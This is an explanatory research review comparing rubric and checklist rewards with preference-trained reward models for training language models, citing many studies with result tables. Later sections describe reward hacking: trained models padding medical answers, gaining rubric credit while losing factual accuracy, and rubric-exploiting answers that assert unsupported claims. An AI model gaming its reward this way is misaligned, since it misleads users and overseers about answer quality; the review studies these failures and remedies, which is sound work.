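The judge often gave different answers the same overall score. When grading Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?", it gave 100 to both a good translation and a string of fragments in several languages. With a checklist, the same judge gave the good translation 95.2 and the fragments 0.

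The benefit also depended on the starting model. When Viswanathan and colleagues started with a version of Qwen that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, checklist training led to a score of 51.7 on FollowBench, while training the model to imitate the answers in the chatbot conversations led to 55.8.

### Better at predicting preferences, worse at teaching

The reward models were generally better than the checklists at picking the preferred answer. On RewardBench, the Skywork reward model chose correctly 89.9% of the time on difficult chat questions, 93.0% on safety and 98.1% on reasoning, compared with 80.7%, 71.4% and 88.5% for the checklists. Yet training on Skywork's labels made the model worse on FollowBench and IFEval.

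This is partly because the tests cover different skills. RewardBench includes refusing dangerous requests, which has little to do with meeting every constraint in a harmless one. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their method is no substitute for safety training.

The training pairs also differed, because the grader had to compare two attempts by the same small model, which were often about equally good. For a request to write a sentence with the word "dense", Skywork gave two acceptable sentences scores of 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. Selecting the pairs with the largest score gaps would tend to keep this pair under Skywork, even though the distinction is arbitrary, and discard it under the checklist judge.

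The kind of error a grader makes matters for training, as well as the number. A grader that is right on 90% of pairs but always picks the longer answer when it is wrong would do better on RewardBench than one that is right on 80% and makes its mistakes at random. But training on the first grader would teach the model to write longer answers, while the second grader's mistakes would mostly cancel out. Viswanathan and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found that accuracy on preferences is a poor guide to how well a reward model works for training.

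In this experiment, each kind of label mostly helped on tests that score answers in a similar way. Checklists worked best where the test counts satisfied constraints, and the strongest reward model worked best where an AI judge picks the answer it prefers. Both kinds of test are a limited measure of truth, because a false answer can have the right number of paragraphs, mention every topic the user listed and win the judge's vote.

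### Rubrics and scores from 1 to 10

Medical and scientific questions bring correctness back in. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and an AI judge (GPT-4o-mini) scores them all. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (its score − the group's mean score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores.

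Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The model then answers further questions, so under GRPO the judge keeps grading answers that earlier grades have shaped, unlike in the DPO experiment. If the judge scores all 16 answers too high by the same amount, subtracting the mean removes the error. If it gives all 16 the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

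One set of runs used conversations from HealthBench, whose doctors wrote criteria for each one, and tested the trained models on 1,000 others. It separates the benefit of a rubric from the benefit of a reference answer:

| Judge's guidance | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10 | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0 | 35.9 |

In the top row, the judge sees the reference answer itself, while in the bottom row, the model writing the rubric sees it. Training on the doctors' own criteria gave 34.8.

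Without a rubric, the reference answer added 7.8 points. Without a reference answer, the rubric added 8.1. Together they added 12.0, less than the sum of the two, so their benefits partly overlap. When the judge had a reference answer, switching from a score to a rubric added 4.2 points. Comparing only the setup with neither (23.9) to the setup with both (35.9) would attribute all 12.0 points to the rubric, almost three times as much.

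That 4.2 is still more than expected from Lin's exam experiment, where judges graded about as reliably with the official answer alone. The results don't conflict, however, because Lin measured agreement between judges, while Gunjal and colleagues measured what a model learned.

Small differences in these figures mean little. In another set of runs, a rubric from the same author, also with reference answers, scored 37.2 instead of 35.9, a difference of 1.3 points. The model-written rubric's 1.1-point lead over the doctors' criteria is therefore not evidence that models write better medical rubrics than doctors.

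The rubric writer's knowledge of medicine can't account for most of the 8.1 points. A rubric can pass that knowledge to a weaker judge, which might explain some of the benefit without a reference answer. But when models of different strengths wrote rubrics without one, the results ranged only from 31.1 to 34.2, and rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter model still led to 31.9. Either criteria help the judge regardless of who wrote them, or a model trained on criteria does well on a test marked by criteria.

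### One score after reading the rubric

In an earlier version of their paper, Gunjal and colleagues compared a weighted sum of yes/no verdicts with one overall score from a judge that had read the whole rubric. They trained some models on about 20,000 medical questions and tested them on HealthBench. They trained others on about 20,000 science questions and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science exam.

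| Grading method in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond (standard deviation over four runs) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.2 | 30.3 (2.9) |
| One score | 24.9 | 34.1 (1.0) |
| One score, with reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 (3.5) |
| Weighted sum, same general criteria for every question | 24.7 | 34.9 (3.7) |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6 | 33.3 (5.0) |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8 | 30.3 (2.0) |
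| One score after reading rubrics by o3-mini | 31.1 | 38.6 (4.1) |
| One score after reading rubrics by GPT-4o | 31.9 | 36.6 (1.9) |

The judge's overall score beat the weighted sum in all four comparisons that used the same rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a judge can weigh the criteria differently for each question, while the weighted sum uses the same few weights for every question.

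One of their medical rubrics shows what can go wrong with fixed weights. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. With the weights used in training, the seven criteria add up to 5.2. An answer that applies the formula, shows the working, uses the patient's data and recommends all 780 units earns, on a lenient reading, 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4, or 46%. An answer that recommends 150 units and explains the danger of correcting too fast, but shows no working, earns 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.5, or 48%. The weighted sum hardly distinguishes the right dose from one five times as large, whereas a judge giving an overall score can treat the overdose as disqualifying.

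An overall score also lets the judge mark down a mistake that no criterion mentions. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that giving each criterion a fixed number of points is a crude way to measure which answer is better. The points reflect how much a criterion ought to count, not how well it separates the answers the model is currently writing, and very different sets of verdicts can add up to the same total. Their method, borrowed from educational testing, treats the whole pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised the average rubric score across four test sets by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO.

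The winning method in the Gunjal experiment is a holistic rating by a judge who has read a rubric. The results therefore support giving a judge written criteria for each question much more strongly than they support building the grade from separate verdicts. When the criteria were the same for every question (the row of general criteria), splitting the grade did not improve results on HealthBench.

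### Tests marked by rubric and tests with an answer key

HealthBench favors models trained on rubrics because it also scores replies with rubrics. A model that learned to add a few extra warnings and follow-up questions to every reply could score higher without making fewer medical errors. Farrow and colleagues found that the benchmark's rubrics usually miss a wrong dose.

GPQA-Diamond is the closest these experiments come to a test of truth, because it has an answer key. The best rubric method scored 38.6%, compared with 34.1% for training on a plain score. The later version of the paper reports a relative gain of 7% over plain scores, about half the 13% these figures imply.

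The exam has only 198 questions, so a lead of 4.5 points is about nine questions. That is roughly two standard errors, judging by the spread over four runs, but this estimate ignores the uncertainty from using so few questions. The lead over a score with a reference answer is 0.9 points, less than two questions. Both weighted sums with question-specific rubrics did worse than the plain score, and training on one of them did not change the model's exam score at all. The fully decomposed grade therefore has no advantage over a holistic one on the only test here with an answer key.

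Other studies have since repeated parts of this comparison. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that keeps revising its rubrics during training, and compares it with training on a single score from the same judge. Giving the single-score judge a reference answer raised results by 1.0 point on GPQA-Diamond and 0.9 on HealthBench, but the rubrics were still 2.0 points ahead on both. The largest gap, 3.9 points, was on a writing test. Some of the lead may come from the revisions, which gave the rubrics information about the model's current weaknesses that the single score lacked.

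The ranking on HealthBench isn't stable either. *ARES* (2026) used the same data and GRPO set-up to compare training on a holistic score, on rubrics written for each question, and on similarity to a reference answer. Similarity to the reference gave the best HealthBench result, at 50.13, but the worst average across all the tests. The paper suggests that it works when a test rewards covering the same content as a standard answer. Question-specific rubrics had the better average.

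The clearest improvement in accuracy comes from a method that grades parts of an answer separately. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B reached 67.3% on reasoning problems when trained without rubrics using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It reached about 69.0% with an ordinary rubric reward for the whole solution, and 72.5% when the criteria were credited to the individual steps they concerned. The method is fragile, since removing one adjustment to the step rewards made accuracy collapse to 56.8%. The study has no holistic rating for comparison, but it suggests that rubrics can improve correctness when the reward identifies where a solution went wrong.

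Researchers can also evaluate a trained model without the rubric used to train it. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two AI judges from different model families rescored the trained model's answers from 1 to 10. The judges were given the correct answer but not the training rubric, and their scores ranked the training methods in the same order as the original scores. This rules out a gain that appears only when answers are scored with the training rubric, although the judges could both favor answers that sound thorough.

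### Rubrics chosen to match preferences

Many newer systems combine rubrics with reward models by learning from preferences how to write criteria. They are not ideal for comparing the two approaches, because their training measures success by agreement with preferences.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, showed a language model a preferred and a rejected answer and asked for criteria that explain the difference. The model then used those criteria to choose between the two answers, and the researchers kept the rubric only if the model picked the preferred one. They used the remaining rubrics to train one model that writes criteria and another that uses them to choose between answers.

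When raters' preferences conflict with the truth, this filter removes the rubrics that track truth. For example, if raters preferred a polished answer with the wrong dose, the filter discards a rubric that rewards the correct dose, because it scores the other answer higher. The filter keeps a rubric that rewards a warm tone and clear headings, because it reproduces the raters' choice.

In the medical and scientific data, the "preferred" answers came from the rankings of two existing reward models rather than from people's choices. The researchers took the highest- and lowest-ranked answers, so the resulting rubrics describe what those reward models rank highly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the models and data they came from.

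The system does train capable models. When the researchers repeated the DPO experiment on the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model trained with their labels scored 79.5 on IFEval, compared with 78.6 for checklists and 76.0 for Skywork. It also scored 47.0 on AlpacaEval, where checklists had lost badly to Skywork, although Skywork matched it once the scores were corrected for length. This is consistent with the rubrics having learned what wins votes. The gain on HealthBench was modest, with a score of 23.8 compared with 21.6 before training, 22.5 for ArmoRM and 22.7 for RM-R1, another reward model.

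Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train the rubric writer and the judge in turns. Each gets a reward of 1 when the judge's choice matches the preference label and 0 when it doesn't, and the judge also gets some credit for following the required format. The paper calls the label "ground truth", though it only records a preference.

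*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that gives a separate verdict on each criterion, so it uses a rubric in the full sense. Jiang, Dong and colleagues found that yes/no verdicts often produce ties. On one set of 488 comparisons, 140 pairs got equal scores. They replaced each verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false", which resolved 98 of the 140 ties correctly. On a second set, this method resolved 68 of 115 ties correctly, hardly better than random numbers, which resolved 67. However, the random numbers also made many correct choices wrong.

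Jiang and colleagues also ran a rare direct comparison of rubric rewards and ordinary reward models under GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score across IFEval and AlpacaEval measures rose from 56.1 to 65.4 with their rubrics and to 63.0 with the Skywork reward model. Another rubric-based system, RIFL, reached only 61.9, so rubrics don't always beat a reward model.

One example from Jiang and colleagues shows how a rubric can favour an inaccurate answer. For a question about the difference between birding and bird watching, RIFL generated criteria about conciseness, organisation and neutral tone. An inaccurate answer met most of these criteria and won, even though the judge had separately marked it as inaccurate. Jiang and colleagues' own rubric focused on whether the answer addressed the question accurately, and the better answer won.

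*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) is the fairest test of whether criteria help a grader learn from preferences. Kawabata and Sugawara trained two kinds of reward model on preferences drawn from the same 5,000 examples. Both reasoned in writing before choosing, but only one used rubrics, and it had also learned to ignore a rubric that looked misleading. A Qwen3-8B model trained with DPO on the rubric version's labels won 40.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons after correction for length, compared with 38.2% for one trained on the other version's labels. For an older model, Tulu3-8B, the figures were 25.0% and 19.0%. Criteria seem to help a reward model make better use of the same preferences. But Kawabata and Sugawara counted a rubric as helpful when it moved the judge toward the preference label, and AlpacaEval measures an AI judge's preferences, so neither the training nor the evaluation checked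 whether answers were correct.

They also found that a bad rubric is worse than none. On difficult pairs, Qwen3-8B chose correctly 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 62.4% with rubrics picked at random, 74.7% with a rubric that GPT-5 had rated highly and 49.3% with one it had rated poorly. GPT-5 knew which answer was meant to be chosen, which inflates the gap between the last two figures.

Settling whether rubrics track truth better would require training both kinds of reward model on the same preferences, including some known to favour false answers, and then counting the errors in what models trained with each one write.

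### Comparing answers on each criterion

Rubrics and pairwise preferences can be combined by having a judge compare two answers on one criterion at a time. Several teams tried this in 2026.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. For each criterion, an answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, with the newest always carrying half the weight. The researchers tested the comparison-based reward and the gradual addition of criteria separately. In the table, the fiction column gives wins against the untrained model, and the HealthBench column gives the reported improvement over it.

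| Reward | Fiction | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, answers scored separately | 57.5% | +8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, answers compared in pairs | 69.6% | not reported |
| Criteria added gradually, answers scored separately | 55.7% | +13.4% |
| Criteria added gradually, answers compared in pairs | 73.9% | +14.6% |
| Different rubric for each conversation | not applicable | +13.5% |

Comparing responses made a large difference for stories but little for medical answers. Motwani and colleagues explain that a judge doesn't need a second answer to tell whether the first lists the side effects, whereas whether a story has a clear plot is easier to judge by comparison. If they are right, pairwise judgment helps least on criteria with definite answers, which are also the ones where correctness is at stake.

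The HealthBench gains are limited evidence because the researchers built their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the model trained on a summary of the marking scheme. Three annotators also compared stories and preferred the trained model's to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. The study shows how to use a rubric more effectively, but it can't show whether rubrics work better than preferences, because no condition used pairwise preferences without a rubric.

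*MatrixReward* (2026) found a similar benefit from comparing answers. Its method averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks when the judge compared answers on each criterion and 57.9 when the judge scored each answer separately.

Jiang and colleagues tested AI judges without using them to train another model. They had one commercial model write rubrics and a second use them on a range of preference benchmarks. The second model agreed with the labels 71.3% of the time when it compared two answers with a rubric and 64.9% when it compared them without one. When it scored each answer separately on the rubric, agreement fell to 42.1%. Ties probably explain much of the drop, but the result shows how much can depend on the way a judge uses a rubric. The labels are preferences, which favors comparing answers over scoring them separately.

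### Larger models

Most of these experiments trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones most people use. Motwani and colleagues tested models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that their method helped larger models more. On fiction, the trained model's win rate against the untrained one rose from 54.6% to 75.2% as model size increased. This test did not compare the method with a reward model.

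*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) tests a 30-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. When used as a judge, the model agreed with preference labels 71.7% of the time without rubrics and 74.8% with them. Asking it to reason step by step didn't reliably help. Choosing training pairs by rubric also raised average accuracy slightly, by 1.55 points, on three sets of questions that have right answers and cover diagrams, charts and scientific images.

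Rubrics may help stronger judges less. In Kawabata and Sugawara's tests, rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of the weaker Tulu3-8B judge by 15.4 points and that of Qwen3-8B by only 3.7. Gunjal and colleagues saw no such pattern when they trained models with four judges. Giving the judge a rubric improved the HealthBench result by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter judge, 0.1 with 14 billion, 0.8 with 32 billion and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. In the RubricBench comparisons, human-written rubrics greatly improved even GPT-5.1, though the pairs were selected to mislead a judge.

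A better score on a list of points does not always mean a better answer. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on a rubric raised a model's coverage by 5.5 points but lowered its score on physicians' criteria by 28.1.

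## When training raises the rubric score and lowers quality

A rubric score can rise while the answers get worse if the judge credits answers with meeting criteria they don't meet, or if the judge is right about every criterion but the rubric leaves out something important. Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tested for each problem separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026).

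The study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, each with a rubric from the public collection RubricHub. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers again. The study collected no human preferences. It compared AI judges using a rubric with AI judges making overall judgments without one.

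### Credit for criteria the answer didn't meet

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of the new credits that all three reference judges reject) / (weight of all the new credits).

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. For larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, training on the weak judge's medical grades also raised the rate by about 25 points, from near 39%.

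The exploitation rate covers only new credits, so 65% doesn't mean most of the final score was false. The reference judges' score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, a real improvement by the rubric's standard. It then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. Some of the increase in the exploitation rate probably reflects this slowdown, because false credits make up a larger share of new credits once real improvements stop.

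On 1,000 HealthBench questions, the model trained with the weak judge also improved at first, from 0.214 to 0.293 in 200 steps, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits and had a language model explain each one. Three kinds of mistake accounted for nearly equal shares of the false credits. The examples in the table are invented.

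| Judge's mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | Names the medicine and gives its dose | Names the medicine only |
| Fills in something the answer never stated | 34.6% | Warns against driving | Mentions that the tablets cause drowsiness |
| Accepts the right topic instead of the right claim | 29.4% | States that the medicine lowers potassium | Advises a potassium test |

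The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in almost the same proportions. The gap was smaller on answers from the untrained model, where the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the strong judge. The researchers counted errors differently for the trained and untrained models, but one would expect the gap to be wider after training if training pushes a model toward answers its judge gets wrong.

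The reference judges also make mistakes. Against medical experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria, their macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.797 to 0.809. The strong training judge scored 0.802 and the weak one 0.763. Since the strong judge was about as accurate as the reference judges, some of the credits it gave and they rejected were probably deserved.

### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

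To look for the other failure, the researchers compared the untrained model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The three reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

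| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a study of how models learn from supplied text, reports a milder case. Answers were much longer after training on rubrics, and they failed the criteria against hallucination about 2% more often.

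Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because rubrics reward including things far more than they penalise faults. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a safety warning or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% penalised faults, such as false statements or fabricated details. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria against faults that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubric authors can list the facts a good answer needs much more easily than every way an answer could be wrong.

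Criteria that reward including a statement can still reward truth. Nearly half of the total weight was for specific statements, such as how pregnancy changes the blood, and the model went from making 21.1% of these to 33.7%. But adding a false sentence beside the required one usually doesn't lower the score.

The evidence for this cause is correlational, because the researchers didn't test whether training a model on rubrics with heavier penalties improved its answers. When they repeated the evaluation on HealthBench questions, factual correctness fell by only 0.42 and the overall rating by 0.24. They link these smaller drops to HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to faults. But the model had never trained on those rubrics, and the judges didn't use them for these ratings, so the different questions are a more likely explanation.

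Another result from the same study suggests that a rubric score depends heavily on guessing which criteria the rubric contains. The untrained model could already satisfy most of the medical criteria when it saw them before answering, and the reference judges scored those answers at 0.75. Without seeing the criteria, the model never scored above 0.38 in the weak-judge run.

### Counting the false claims

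The judges without rubrics were in effect using a short rubric of their own, and it favoured short answers. Their instructions required them to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. They also had to score conciseness before giving an overall rating.

A separate count of claims is a better check. The researchers counted correct and incorrect claims in the model's answers to 200 questions at eight points in training. They compared each answer only with the model's other answers to the same question. Hard questions produce both low rubric scores and many errors, so comparing answers across questions would hide any effect of training.

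| Correlation with | Inclusion criteria met | Criteria against faults met |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | +0.439 | +0.004 |
| Number of incorrect claims | +0.204 | −0.078 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Answers that met more inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but only because they contained more claims overall. If 5% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 28 claims has a 76% chance. The longer answer also gives the reader more true information. For a patient who may act on any one of the claims, the number of errors probably matters more than the error rate.

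*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives further reason not to treat judgments made without a rubric as the truth. Two AI judges compared Qwen3-4B's answers from before and after rubric training, without seeing any rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the answers from before training in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%, so at least one of the judges is a very poor guide to answer quality.

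Exams with answer keys show much less damage. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the medically trained model's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.6%, and an 8-billion-parameter version barely changed. On GPQA-Diamond, the models trained on science rubrics improved from 41.1% to 44.7% and from 42.9% to 49.8%. The judges without rubrics are probably right that the long medical answers contain more false statements, but these models lost little medical knowledge.

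### Rubrics that reward a dishonest answer

A rubric can also give credit for the false statement itself. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models write rubrics for 150 questions that could not be answered from the supplied evidence. An honest answer had to say so. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as highly as possible. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if this answer scored at least as high as a prepared honest one while claiming something the evidence didn't support. That happened on 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model wrote the rubrics.

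One question required a single definitive probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials of whether it prevents infection and nothing from which to calculate a probability. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet still gave full credit on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance of a benefit. An answer giving that figure scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained why nobody could derive the number, scored 36.

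The rubrics seem to be at fault, not the questions. On 45 of the hardest questions, rubrics based on a written statement of what the evidence did and didn't allow were never exploited. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence only reduced the exploitation rate on those questions, from 36% to 22% for rubrics written by Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for those by GPT-5.6-sol, and from 67% to 49% for those by Sonnet 5.

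The rates are uncertain because a language model decided which claims the evidence supported. Using the same rubrics, answers and scores, Qin and colleagues got an exploitation rate of 33%, 67% or 76%, depending on which model did this check. They also didn't train any model on the rubrics. Opus could read each rubric, while a model in training normally has to discover what scores well by trial and error. Finally, they didn't test judges without rubrics, which may also prefer confident answers. Fein and colleagues found that preference in the reward models they tested.

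Rubrics can distort training even if the model never learns to exploit them. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* warns that when a model revises the rubric for another model in its family, training may reward the second model simply for sharing the first one's standards.

### Changing how the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* challenges Mahmoud's explanation most directly, attributing much of the decline to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the same medical criteria with different aggregation rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the answers separately on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics (the coverage score) and on the physicians' consensus criteria.

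| Reward used in training | Physicians' consensus criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score after reading the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

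Shortening the answers recovered hardly any of the lost quality. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of it, and using a single overall score recovered slightly more. A single overall score also beat the weighted sum in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues.

The researchers could see the problem with the sum before any training. They edited 300 answers from the untrained model and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without saying anything useful about it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

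Grouping changes this incentive through the formula

score = (total weight of the groups in which the answer meets every criterion) / (total weight of all the groups).

Suppose a group has one easy criterion and one hard criterion that the model meets 10% of the time. Under a weighted sum, an answer gets credit for meeting the easy criterion even if it fails the hard one, whereas under grouping it gets that credit only if it is among the 10% of answers that also meet the hard one.

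The result depends on which criteria are grouped together. In the dosing rubric from the start of this report, the answer with the wrong dose won by 6/9 to 5/9. If the dose is grouped with side effects, and the warning about other medicines with the advice on seeing a doctor, the answer with the right dose wins by 5/9 to 4/9. If the dose is instead grouped with the warning, and side effects with the advice, the answer with the right dose scores zero and the other 4/9.

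The full method, ProRubric, has a language model rewrite each group and add a failure clause, such as one that cancels the group's credit if the answer delays urgent care. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. The ProRubric model met both in 5,300 characters.

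Even so, every reward in the table left the model well below its starting point on the physicians' criteria. Changing the sum recovered less than 40% of the loss, so Mahmoud's explanation that the rubrics omit important faults could account for much of the rest. In science, grouping the original criteria or scoring them as a whole recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost.

A model trained to copy RubricHub's example responses scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, higher than the models trained with any of these rewards, with coverage similar to ProRubric's. But its accuracy on MedQA fell from 65.2% to 59.5%.

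### Penalties for errors

If rubrics put too little weight on faults, one remedy is to penalise those faults. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) does this for mathematics, with a reward that marks down flaws in the reasoning. A "miracle step" is a jump to the right answer without a valid derivation. Training with this reward cut the number of miracle steps from 175 to 50, and solutions that ignored the conditions for an operation from 232 to 113. Some smaller faults became more common, and solutions got longer. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the share of problems with at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

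Medical advice is harder to check than mathematical reasoning, and *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a technical report on a medical model, describes a more elaborate system for checking it. Training on fixed rubrics had led the previous model to pad its answers, fall back on defensive templates and invent details. For the new model, the developers added a program that splits each answer into claims and searches medical sources for evidence on each.

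A simple penalty on the share of false claims is easy to dilute. An answer with two false claims out of ten has an error rate of 20%, and ten trivial true statements would halve it. The developers therefore merged repeated claims and gave more weight to those closest to the answer's main content. A harsh penalty can also teach the model to say as little as possible, so they phased it in as the rubric score rises:

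reward = rubric score − λ × (weighted share of claims that are false or uncertain), where λ = sigmoid(10 × (rubric score − 0.85) / 0.2).

At a rubric score of 0.75, λ is close to 0, and at 0.95 it is close to 1. If false or uncertain claims have a weighted share of 30% in an answer that scores 0.75, its reward is about 0.75. If the model adds enough detail to reach 0.95 without reducing that share, the reward falls to about 0.65, so training no longer favors the extra detail. Below 0.75, though, false claims barely reduce the reward.

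To save time, the fact-checker reuses its verdicts on similar claims, and the developers acknowledge that it can confuse claims whose doses differ slightly. The finished model scored 44.4 on HealthBench-Hard, ahead of GPT-5.2, but many other parts of its training had changed too, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the penalty.

### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed rubric gives the model being trained the same target at every step. *Baichuan-M3* keeps a core set of criteria and adds others in response to what the model does. A language model looks for answers that score well despite hidden faults and drafts criteria against those faults, which human experts then review. *Baichuan-M3* adds a new criterion only if many answers violate it, and removes it once the model being trained consistently meets it.

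*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler method, ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step so that no single criterion earned points every time. All the answers being compared for a question were still graded on the same criteria. GPT-4o-mini graded answers during training, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the model's answers to separate test questions. The table shows Sonnet's scores for Qwen3-8B on HealthBench-Hard and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. "Late" is the average score over the last 200 of 600 steps.

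| Criteria ignored at each step | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Ignoring criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the peaks barely changed. In science, a model that trained on every criterion and stopped at its peak would have scored about ten points higher than either alternative did late in training.

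Random selection also works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria all reward a clear structure and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored only 12.5% of the time. So Yang and colleagues also tried ignoring similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

### Stronger judges and stopping earlier

A stronger judge reduced both kinds of damage in Mahmoud's experiments. GPT-5.4, grading without a rubric, rated the medical model 2.26 points lower overall after training with the weak judge and 0.95 points lower after training with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. The remaining decline may be due to criteria missing from the rubric, which a better judge can't supply.

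Strong judges are expensive, though. Sonnet cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is why Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic checks. Such checks can show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and then calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers with and without the rubric in view:

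gap = average of [log p(answer, given the question) − log p(answer, given the question and rubric)],

where each log probability is an average per token. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model comes to write the same way whether or not it can see the rubric. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the reference judges' score. The weak judge's score, by contrast, kept rising until the end or very near it.

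This signal can detect when a model has stopped improving on the rubric, but it can't detect a fault the rubric doesn't cover. Sonnet's scores in the dropout experiments have the same limit, because Sonnet graded with rubrics.

### Over-optimised reward models

Reward models trained on preferences fail in a similar way. Leo Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that when a language model trains against a reward model for long enough, its score on a better measure rises and then falls, while the score the reward model gives it keeps rising. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares this decline to models padding their answers to satisfy completeness criteria.

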